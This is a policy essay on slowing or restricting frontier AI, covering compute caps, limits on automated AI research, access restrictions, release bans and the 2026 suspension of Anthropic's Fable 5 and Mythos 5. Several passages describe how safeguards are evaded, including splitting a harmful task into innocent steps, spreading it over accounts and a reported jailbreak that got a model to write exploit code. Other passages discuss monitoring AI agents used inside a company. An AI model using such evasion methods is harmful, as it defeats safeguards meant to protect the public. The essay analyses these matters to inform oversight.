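On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that four bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. On January 24 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced that it would not let Boeing raise MAX production above 38 aircraft a month until it was satisfied with the company's quality control. Boeing had been planning for about 50.

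This limit was more closely connected to the hazard than Wells Fargo's was. Each aircraft from a careless assembly line may carry a new defect, and a slower line gives workers and inspectors more time. At the FAA's request, Boeing drew up a repair plan within 90 days, and the agency then tracked measures such as parts shortages and hours of rework. On October 17, 2025, it allowed Boeing to raise production to 42 aircraft a month, an increase of about 10 percent after almost 21 months.

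For most of that time, Boeing built fewer aircraft than the cap allowed. At 38 a month it could have built 456 in a year, but in 2024 it delivered only 265 737s because of its own repair work, extra inspections and a strike that stopped the line for weeks. It didn't reach 38 a month until the second quarter of 2025. The cap had little effect before then, but it limited the recovery, when the company would have been most tempted to hurry.

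A compute cap could work the same way. Developers order chips and build data centers far in advance, so a limit on next year's growth might not change how much compute a company uses this year, but it would affect the contracts the company is signing now. This makes such a limit useful on an early rung but poorly suited to an emergency.

### Counting operations

A regulator can't count operations by inspecting a data center, so it has to calculate them from the number of chips, their speed, how long they ran and how much of their capacity the developer used. For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 35 percent of capacity, and about 1.9 × 10²⁶ at 25 percent. With a limit of 2 × 10²⁶, compliance would depend on a utilization figure that only the developer knows. The total also depends on the precision of the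 arithmetic, since many chips do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

Cloud providers are an independent source of information about training compute, because they know how many chips a customer rented and for how long. In 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to assess whether a customer intended to train a model large enough for the bill to cover, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A federal executive order issued in October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Providers' records help least with companies that own their data centers, and a developer can also rent through someone else.

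A run may also be spread over several sites. Google trained the largest version of its first Gemini model across more than one data center, so a regulator who checked buildings one at a time would have seen only parts of the run. Developers can also split a run over time by stopping and later continuing from the same weights. A cap should therefore count the compute used to train a model together with the compute used to train any earlier models whose weights it builds on.

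The largest gap in a cap on pretraining compute is the compute used afterward. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its chart showed about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, so a threshold on pretraining alone would have missed roughly half. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, avoids this by counting compute used for reinforcement learning and other later changes toward its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. However, that threshold only determines which models the law covers and doesn't limit their training compute.

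Inference is harder to classify. A company can run a strong model to produce practice problems and worked answers, then train another model on them. The second model gains much of the first one's ability with far fewer training operations. In the company's records, the compute that produced the answers may look just like the compute that serves customers.

Better technology could reduce reliance on companies' own figures. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, describe three approaches: spot checks that rerun part of a computation, AI systems trusted by both sides that inspect confidential data, and power meters that show what type of work a data center is doing. None is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on the problem. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warn that without such tools "pacing"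 AI development could become a euphemism for pausing it.

A regulator could read every report that California's SB 53 requires and the FRONTIER Act would require and still not know how many chips run research agents. SB 53 requires large developers to report their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026 that Fist and colleagues describe, would have developers send similar summaries to the Commerce Department.

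### California's cap on recursive self-improvement

On November 18, 2026, California Governor Newsom's government proposed giving the state the power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The proposal is based on a report that the state's Government Operations Agency wrote with advice from four outside experts. Its recommendations are not yet law.

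Under the plan Wiblin describes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that fraction if it judged the risk unacceptable. Wiblin, a podcast host who strongly supports the plan, argues that fully automated AI research could become possible by the summer of 2027. He also notes that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, left the cap out when he listed the parts of the report he welcomed.

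Quarterly reports could be useful even if the state never set a cap, since they would show for the first time how fast automated research is growing. The cap itself has two weaknesses. Wiblin warns that companies could relabel AI research as something else unless the law defines it tightly. The cap also limits only a share of compute, so the amount used for automated research could grow with the total. If the developer with 1 million chips could use 10 percent of them for research agents and its total grew to 5 million, the number of chips running those agents could rise from 100,000 to 500,000 without a violation. More efficient agents would also get more research out of each chip. To hold automated research down, the state would have to limit the amount as well as the share, or keep cutting the percentage.

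The Institute for Progress proposes something similar, with more emphasis on where resources should go. The government would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. A company that crossed that level would have incentives to move computing power and staff to serving customers, building new applications or making further automation safer. A developer could accept this more easily than an asset cap because it would keep earning money from its hardware. The proposal would require the same records of who uses which chips.

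### Amodei's waiting period and capability thresholds

On November 30, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published his own outline for federal legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles, two of which concern speed. One is speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the other is pacing the frontier as a whole.

According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the speed limit would bar a company from using a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for its own models and that Amodei compares the mechanism to the control rods in a nuclear reactor.

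Making a company wait before it uses a new model in its research causes a longer delay when the model would speed up that research more. Suppose a company needs 180 days of research at its present speed to build its next model, and the model it has just finished would double that speed. Without a wait, the next model takes 90 days. With a 60-day wait, the company does 60 days of work at the old speed and the remaining 120 days' worth in 60, so the next model takes 120 days, a delay of 30. If the new model made research ten times faster, the next model would take 18 days without the wait and 72 with it, a delay of 54. However good the models become, a 60-day wait allows at most about six rounds of models improving their successors in a year, a 90-day wait about four, and Anthropic's 14-day wait about 26.

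A waiting period also avoids the problem of counting operations, but it is hard to decide when a model is "much more capable" than the last one. A company could improve its models in steps too small to trigger the wait. Someone would also need to be inside the company during those weeks to check what the new model was doing, and the outside evaluators Amodei wants laboratories to admit could do this.

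UA.News reports that Amodei considers two ways for the law to pace frontier development. It could limit the computing power that companies spend on increasing capability, or block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safety measures. He prefers the thresholds, which an agency would set, but gives no values for them. Thresholds solve the effective compute problem because a dangerous model crosses them whether it became dangerous through better methods or more hardware. But an inspector can check a compute limit before a run starts, while a capability test needs at least a partly trained model, whose weights someone could already steal. It would make sense to use compute to identify early which runs need watching, and tests during those runs to decide whether they may continue.

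### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published a shorter statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes limits on how intelligent AI systems may become relative to people, which could rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. The stated reason is that people may be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if it is perfectly aligned, meaning that it shares its makers' intentions. The proposal would also require developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The main requirement for the first threshold would be monitorability, meaning that people can still follow what the model is doing.

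OpenAI wants to define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the word that comes next a one-in-eight chance on average, its perplexity is 8, and a better model that gives it a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. The advantage for a regulator is that perplexity falls fairly regularly as training compute grows, so a developer can forecast it before a run.

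A perplexity threshold has serious defects as a legal limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure doesn't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Developers get many of those gains from reinforcement learning, so a perplexity threshold would miss them, as a limit on pretraining would. InfoCom also reports that OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. A regulator would need a secret test text and the right to run it on every company's models.

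The statement leaves out who would set the limits, who would enforce them and what would happen to a company that exceeded one. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. One such detail is what happens to a model that fails the monitorability requirement. The company will already have trained the model, so the limit would have little effect unless someone could stop the company from using it.

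## Narrowing who may use a model and what it may do

Compute caps do not affect existing models, so the next step is access restrictions, which limit who may use those models and what the models may do. These restrictions work only while the developer controls the weights.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) set out options for such restrictions in *Deployment corrections*, a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They expected tests before release to miss some dangers, and users to find ways of making a released model more powerful. They sorted a company's possible responses into five groups: restricting particular users, limiting how often people may use the model, limiting its abilities, limiting the purposes it may serve, and shutting it down.

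In one hypothetical case, a company lets customers send more requests per hour. This makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and journalists discover that someone is using them to destabilize a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it had approved in advance, such as emergency services, and lifts the limit several months later.

O'Brien and colleagues wanted companies to combine these tools as each incident required. A regulator's ladder also needs a fixed sequence and an entry for a company's own staff, which their toolkit does not include.

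### Six restrictions, from mild to severe

| Restriction | What the developer must do | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Usage limits | Cap the requests each account may send | Send requests until the service refuses |
| Identity checks | Verify customers, and make firms that build on the model verify theirs | Try to open an account under a false name |
| Blocked functions | Train the model to refuse, and screen its answers | Hire testers to get past the block |
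| No tools or internet access | Switch off browsing, running code and links to other software | Ask the model to use each tool; inspect the settings |
| Approved customers only | Admit only organizations on a list | Compare the list with usage logs |
| Limits on internal use | Restrict which staff and agents may use the model, and for what | Read access logs inside the company |

The order is approximate because limiting a model to an approved list of users for one week may cost a company less than permanently blocking a function that many customers pay for.

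Usage limits slow abusers down but do not stop them. If an attack takes 10,000 requests and each account may send 50 an hour, one account needs 200 hours, but 100 accounts need only 2. Usage limits therefore need identity checks to keep one person from opening 100 accounts. Even with those checks, they do not prevent a model from giving a single dangerous answer.

Companies can identify paying customers fairly easily but know much less about people who reach the model through another firm's app. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest that the firms behind such apps may have to check their own users and share the data.

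Blocking a function usually takes several layers of safeguards. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the ones for the company's mid-2026 flagship model. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks. It also runs classifiers, programs that check an answer while the model is writing it. If a classifier flags a possible serious violation, the system can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. OpenAI may then review the account's other conversations.

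Classifiers also block legitimate requests. Suppose a model receives a million requests a day about computer security, and 100 of them come from attackers. A classifier that catches 95 percent of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the others will stop 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. If a regulator insists on catching the last five harmful requests, the classifier will probably block even more legitimate ones.

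A few refusals don't prove that a block works. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, warns in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that abusers can split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps or spread it over several accounts. Many developers therefore give their testers at least as much access as they expect a real attacker to have, and a regulator's testers would need the same.

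When a developer removes a model's tools, a person has to act on the model's output. A model without internet access can still write a program that attacks a website, but somebody has to run it. However, the developer can only switch off the tools it operates. A customer can write software that passes the model's text to a browser and returns the result, and this may look like an ordinary conversation to the developer. Removing tools is therefore more useful against accidents with agents than against skilled attackers.

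An approved list protects better when the company cannot tell which users are dangerous, but it depends on the approved customers' security. In another hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, people use a leaked model to work out how to defeat a rival model's filters. That model's developer considers keeping access open for approved customers but withdraws the model from everyone, because the attackers could break into the approved accounts.

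### The restricted releases of 2026

By 2025 large developers had also started to use access controls to loosen safeguards for some users. The Frontier Model Forum describes giving the public a model with full safeguards and giving verified users, such as vaccine researchers, a version with fewer. In 2026 companies and the American government applied both approaches to whole models.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large cyberattacks more likely. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, reports that the model found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers during testing. Anthropic consulted the federal cybersecurity agency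 but made the decision itself.

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* named partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. In June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. Anthropic chose organizations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet security requirements, which Anthropic did not list.

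Anthropic set no end date, saying general release would have to wait for safeguards that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built. By June 12 it had nevertheless released Fable 5, the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with added safeguards against risky uses. The version with fewer safeguards was still restricted in November, more than seven months after the program began. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, this version is available to vetted security teams and life scientists, and the company keeps their data for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Those records would also let a regulator check who was using the model and why.

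Comparing two versions of one model gives a rough idea of how much blocking hinders ordinary users. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports scores of 75.3 percent for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6 percent for Fable 5.2, and attributes such gaps to the safeguards. These are the company's own figures, and blocking certainly hinders security specialists more.

The government was more directly involved in the release of GPT-5.6. At its request, OpenAI began a preview on June 26 with about 20 partners. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, relaying a report by The Information, traces the request to talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called Altman and warned OpenAI not to go ahead without approval from more agencies.

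OpenAI said publicly only that it had told the government about its partners' participation, but Altman told staff in a memo quoted by The Decoder that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis." Nobody published a criterion for access beyond "trusted partners."

The preview also covered two cheaper models in the series, Terra and Luna, although OpenAI said Terra performed about as well as its earlier GPT-5.5. Holding back Terra probably reduced the danger much less than holding back Sol, the flagship. A regulator should base each model's restrictions on that model's own test results.

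The restriction lasted 13 days. The Commerce Department's testing center ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. The department then cleared a general release for July 9.

OpenAI restricted one set of functions in its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, while selling the rest. On September 1 it placed the model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. Two days later OpenAI began a wider release of a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. It planned to expand access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a program called Daybreak. This measure is narrower than the GPT-5.6 preview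 and probably better, as long as the block on the public version holds.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 with restricted initial access, Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Companies sometimes restrict early access for reasons other than safety. OpenAI planned to offer a very fast version of Sol, running on hardware from the chip company Cerebras, to selected customers first because it was still adding capacity. Before giving a company credit for a limited launch, regulators should ask why the company limited access and what would end the limit.

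### When nobody knows a user's nationality

On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including US citizens. An email address, a payment card and a US internet connection do not reveal a user's citizenship.

Two weeks later the government let some "trusted" American organizations use Mythos 5 again, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. A developer can apply that kind of limit because it knows which organization holds each account. Before ordering a restriction based on a characteristic of users, a regulator should find out whether the developer records that characteristic. If it doesn't, the regulator can order identity checks with a deadline and use a list of approved organizations until the checks are ready.

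Nationality is also a poor guide to danger. Glasswing's new partners in June came from many countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. A ban on foreign users would shut out a foreign water company that wanted to repair its own software, while an American criminal with an ordinary account could keep using the model.

### When a model is more dangerous inside the company

Suppose a developer offers a model to 50 partners and screens every answer, while 400 of its own researchers run the same model as an agent, without screening and with permission to change the company's code. Cutting the partners to 20 would not reduce the larger danger, which comes from internal use, and might increase that use by freeing chips.

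A company can apply a version of each customer restriction to its own staff. It can limit how many agents a researcher may run, list the staff who may use the model, and screen the model's answers to them. The Frontier Model Forum also describes sandboxing, or running a model in a closed environment with little or no access to networks and files. Companies can require a person to approve any code before it runs, and limit how long an agent may work alone. Amodei's proposed waiting period before using new models in research would also limit internal use.

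Limits on internal use place almost no burden on outsiders, but customers would not notice if the company ignored them. A regulator therefore needs logs that neither the researchers nor the model can alter, and someone inside the company to read them. That person could be an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access like an employee's. An order limiting internal use should require an embedded evaluator from the first day, even though the five-rung ladder puts monitors two rungs above such orders.

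### Defenders who need the blocked function

To find out whether a flaw in a hospital's network is serious, a security specialist may have to write an attack that exploits it. A classifier receives the same request from the specialist and from a criminal. Mark Lambert of ArmorCode, a security company, complains in SecurityBrief that "attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI."

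Anthropic lets all users review code, find flaws in their own programs and fix known problems, but its classifiers may interrupt work such as analyzing malicious software. Specialists can apply to its Cyber Verification Program to have these blocks reduced. The program originally had one level of access and now has three. According to Cycode, a security company that has joined the program, Anthropic still blocks verified users from work with little or no defensive use, such as writing ransomware.

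Verification has so far reached a small part of those who need it. Glasswing had about 200 partners after its June expansion, at most about one in a thousand of the hundreds of thousands of organizations that Anthropic estimated would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

An approved list gives defenders a head start, but it is worthwhile only if they repair flaws before the head start ends. That time is short, since Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, but Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck. A regulator deciding how long to keep the list should therefore track how many flaws have been repaired, and should add defenders quickly where they would speed up the work.

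### Who picks the customers

Altman said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI argued that the GPT-5.6 process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders. Officials who approve customers one at a time could also favor political allies or punish a company they dislike. The Decoder suggests that the June order against Anthropic probably resulted in part from the company's dispute with the Pentagon over its refusal to allow uses such as domestic mass surveillance. After seeing this happen to a rival, a company may not feel free to refuse a voluntary request.

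One reply is that someone always chooses who gets a restricted model, and a company has its own biases. Anthropic named one large bank, JPMorganChase, as a Glasswing partner. On the day the program began, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve privately briefed the heads of five competing banks on what the model could do. The Yale Journal on Regulation article objects that the meeting produced no rules or written record. A bank left out of the program could not appeal to anyone.

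The government can write the rule and leave the choice of customers to the developer. Bank regulators already restrict brokered deposits this way, without approving individual depositors. An AI regulator could publish a category of eligible users, such as organizations that maintain widely used software and pass a security check. The developer would admit applicants who met the definition, the regulator would audit a sample, and anyone refused could appeal. The list would expire on a fixed date unless the regulator justified an extension.

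Mint's *OpenAI set for broad GPT-5.6 rollout after US govt nod* reported that officials handled the GPT-5.6 release case by case, without a fixed framework. Altman's objection therefore applies fully to that release, but much less to a published category with an expiry date. Approving customers by name may still be reasonable in the first days after someone discovers a serious danger, before anyone has had time to write a definition.

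## Orders that forbid or withdraw a release

When a developer cannot tell dangerous customers from harmless ones, limiting access may not be enough, and a regulator may have to keep the model from everyone with a release ban, the third rung of the ladder. The ban may briefly delay one company or suddenly take the model away from millions of people, depending mainly on whether anyone already uses it.

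### Four kinds of order

| Order | What the developer must do | Who bears most of the cost | Can the regulator undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a first release | Keep a new model off the market, with no set end | The developer | Yes, by approving a later request |
| Temporary hold | Delay the release until a date, or until it finishes a task such as a test | The developer | Yes, with some lost sales |
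| Suspension | Switch off a model that people already use, with the possibility of return | Customers | Yes, except for customers who have left |
| Recall | Retrieve or disable copies that other people hold | Customers and anyone else with a copy | Only by supplying the copies again |

A mistaken two-week hold on a release costs the developer two weeks of sales. Suspending a released model by mistake for the same period also breaks the products other companies built on it, so a regulator should need stronger evidence to order a suspension. But a model in use may already be causing harm, which leaves less time to gather that evidence.

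A recall usually means getting physical products back from customers or shops. A developer that runs a model only on its own servers has nothing to collect, so it carries out a suspension and a recall in the same way, by switching the model off. The two orders differ once copies exist elsewhere, such as on a customer's computers. European Union law distinguishes withdrawing an AI system, which stops further supply, from recalling it, which also covers copies already supplied.

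### The FDA's clinical holds

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a standard procedure for temporary holds. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first file an application with its animal studies, its manufacturing methods and its plan for the trial. It may start 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects by imposing a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one already under way. Section 312.42 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out how a hold works:

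1. The FDA needs one of the listed grounds. For the earliest trials, these include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, unqualified doctors, misleading information for those doctors, and too little data to judge the risk. For later trials, the FDA can also object to a design that clearly cannot meet the trial's own objectives.
2. Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, the agency first tries to settle the problem with the company.
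3. The agency can impose the hold by telephone, with a brief explanation. It must send a written one within 30 days.
4. Doctors may not start new patients on the drug. Patients already taking it must stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.
5. The company responds to every problem that the FDA identified.
6. The agency has 30 days from a complete response to lift the hold or explain why it will not. The company can ask for reconsideration.

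If the FDA does nothing for 30 days after the first application, the trial may begin. Once the agency imposes a hold, the trial cannot resume without its permission, even if the agency misses its deadline. An AI regulator could copy both defaults. A developer could then launch a new model if the review ran late, but would still need permission to relaunch a model with a known fault.

The FDA can also impose a partial hold, which stops only some of the work. A partial hold may let enrolled patients continue while barring new ones, or allow low doses but not higher ones. The equivalents for an AI model would be barring new customers and blocking one function.

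A company often stops before a regulator tells it to. AstraZeneca chose to pause its Covid-19 vaccine trials on September 6, 2020, after a British volunteer developed unexplained neurological symptoms, but it needed each regulator's permission to resume. British regulators let the trial there restart six days later, while the FDA did not allow the American trial to restart until October 23.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

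The grounding of the 737 MAX in 2019 was a suspension, since airlines were already flying hundreds of the aircraft. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The FAA had airlines give pilots instructions for handling the fault and let the aircraft keep flying. In December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

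An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day, and European regulators followed on March 12, while the FAA still said it had no basis for an order. On March 13, after satellite data and evidence from the wreckage pointed to similarities between the two accidents, the FAA barred American airlines from flying the MAX and everyone else from flying it in US territory.

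The grounding lasted 20 months, partly because testing turned up more problems. In June 2019, FAA pilots using a simulator found another fault in the flight-control computer. When the agency lifted its order on November 18, 2020, it published the conditions for return. Before an aircraft carried passengers again, its airline had to:

- install software that compares two sensors and limits how often and how strongly the system can push the nose down
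- install a display warning for when the sensors disagree
- reroute wiring that controls the tail
- test the sensors and make a flight without passengers
- retrain its pilots, partly in a simulator.

The FAA also inspected each newly built MAX instead of leaving that to Boeing. European regulators decided separately and cleared the aircraft in January 2021.

A suspension can also be brief if the regulator knows what to look for. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel. Eighteen days later, it approved detailed inspection instructions, and each aircraft could fly again once it passed.

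### What AI regulators lack

The FDA and the FAA both had legal power and information before anything went wrong. Anyone testing a new drug on Americans must file data first. An airline needs a certificate of airworthiness to fly an aircraft, and the FAA knew who operated each American MAX. American AI regulators have neither a compulsory filing nor a certificate to withhold. An executive order of June 2, 2026, invites developers to give the government access to some models for up to 30 days before release, but it expressly creates no mandatory licensing, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis.

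Aviation regulators could also define a repair. Investigators traced the crashes to software that relied on a single sensor, and engineers added a second. Developers have no equally complete repair for jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that probably no developer can currently make a model that resists all of them. A suspension that ended only when nobody could bypass a model's safeguards might therefore never end. A workable condition has to be based on something measurable, such as how often a known jailbreak succeeds or how much effort testers need to find a new one.

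### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the United States suspended an AI model for the first time, without any of those preparations. On June 9, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a few Glasswing partners.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told the company. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding in a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

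Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the letter, via Bloomberg. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a license to send either model abroad or give it to any "foreign person," wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. He also warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, Reuters reported in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being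 diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

Lutnick's rule caused a worldwide shutdown, although he did not order one. Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore could not comply by blocking foreign internet connections, and it did not know its users' nationalities. It knew which organizations used Mythos 5 but switched that model off too, presumably because many of them employ foreigners.

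Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the dispute over whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. On June 23, a company sued over the order.

### The dispute over the bypass

According to Anthropic, the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. In its June 12 statement, the company said it had seen the technique reveal a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, reports that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It also reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

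Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

Administration officials said the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities. They did not consider rival models a comparable threat because those models were below Mythos's level. One official told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway (*They screwed us*, 2026). David Sacks, a presidential adviser, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). A source close to Anthropic denied this, telling Fox Business that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything (*Trump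 admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Anthropic and the government were partly answering different questions. Anthropic's tests show that this bypass gave users nothing they could not get elsewhere, but not whether someone could widen it to reach the much stronger abilities that the safeguards were supposed to block. If small bypasses often lead to larger ones, the government had reason to worry about a small one in this model but not in a weaker one. Anthropic's best evidence against that concern is that testers, including some from the government, spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

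Officials also worried about who had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government approved a list of 111 organizations and that Anthropic later told it about roughly 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

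An export rule makes more sense as a response to that concern than to a jailbreak, which works the same way for users of any nationality. A partial suspension was probably possible for the jailbreak. Anthropic could have sent all security-related requests to an older model until it had a fix, leaving Fable 5 available for everything else. When its safeguards block a request, Anthropic now sends that request to Opus 4.8.

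The two sides also disagree about what happened before the release. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved it. A source close to the company made a weaker claim to Axios, that the government knew of the plan and did not object. A formal approval step would have left a record of whether the government approved the release.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call," S&P Global (2026) reports. He also said that such letters do not need the review by other departments that license applications receive, and that the department's assessments of AI risk come from its testing center. According to Anthropic, researchers at that center tested both the original and improved safeguards and considered them extraordinarily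 strong. This leaves the order's urgency unexplained, though it does not prove that the order was a mistake.

### How the government lifted the order

Anthropic's technical staff met officials in Washington the following Monday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On June 18, two House members from each party wrote to Lutnick. Among other things, they asked what technical evidence he had, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what criteria would end the restriction (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The FDA's rules settle these points before any hold begins.

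Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on June 26 Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5. His letter also covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic, but it did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, therefore returned first, even though the reported bypass concerned Fable 5. This sequence makes sense if the danger was foreign access, because the government could name every organization allowed to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the letter's terms include an evaluation of "diversion risks."

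Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that he gave no criteria for reimposing them and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

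Anthropic also trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The company says this classifier wrongly flags ordinary programming requests more often, so Fable 5's users are inconvenienced by a fix for what Anthropic considers a minor problem.

| | Clinical hold | 737 MAX grounding, 2019 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Listed in a public regulation | Similarities between two crashes | Possible diversion to foreign military intelligence; reported bypass |
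| Warning | Discussion first, unless danger is immediate | None in the emergency | A phone call with a 90-minute deadline |
| Explanation | In writing within 30 days | Public order | Private letter without technical details |
| Scope | All or part of a trial | Every MAX | Foreign users on paper, everyone in practice |
| Way back | Answer the listed problems | Published repairs and training | Negotiation |
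| Length | Varies | 20 months | 18 days |

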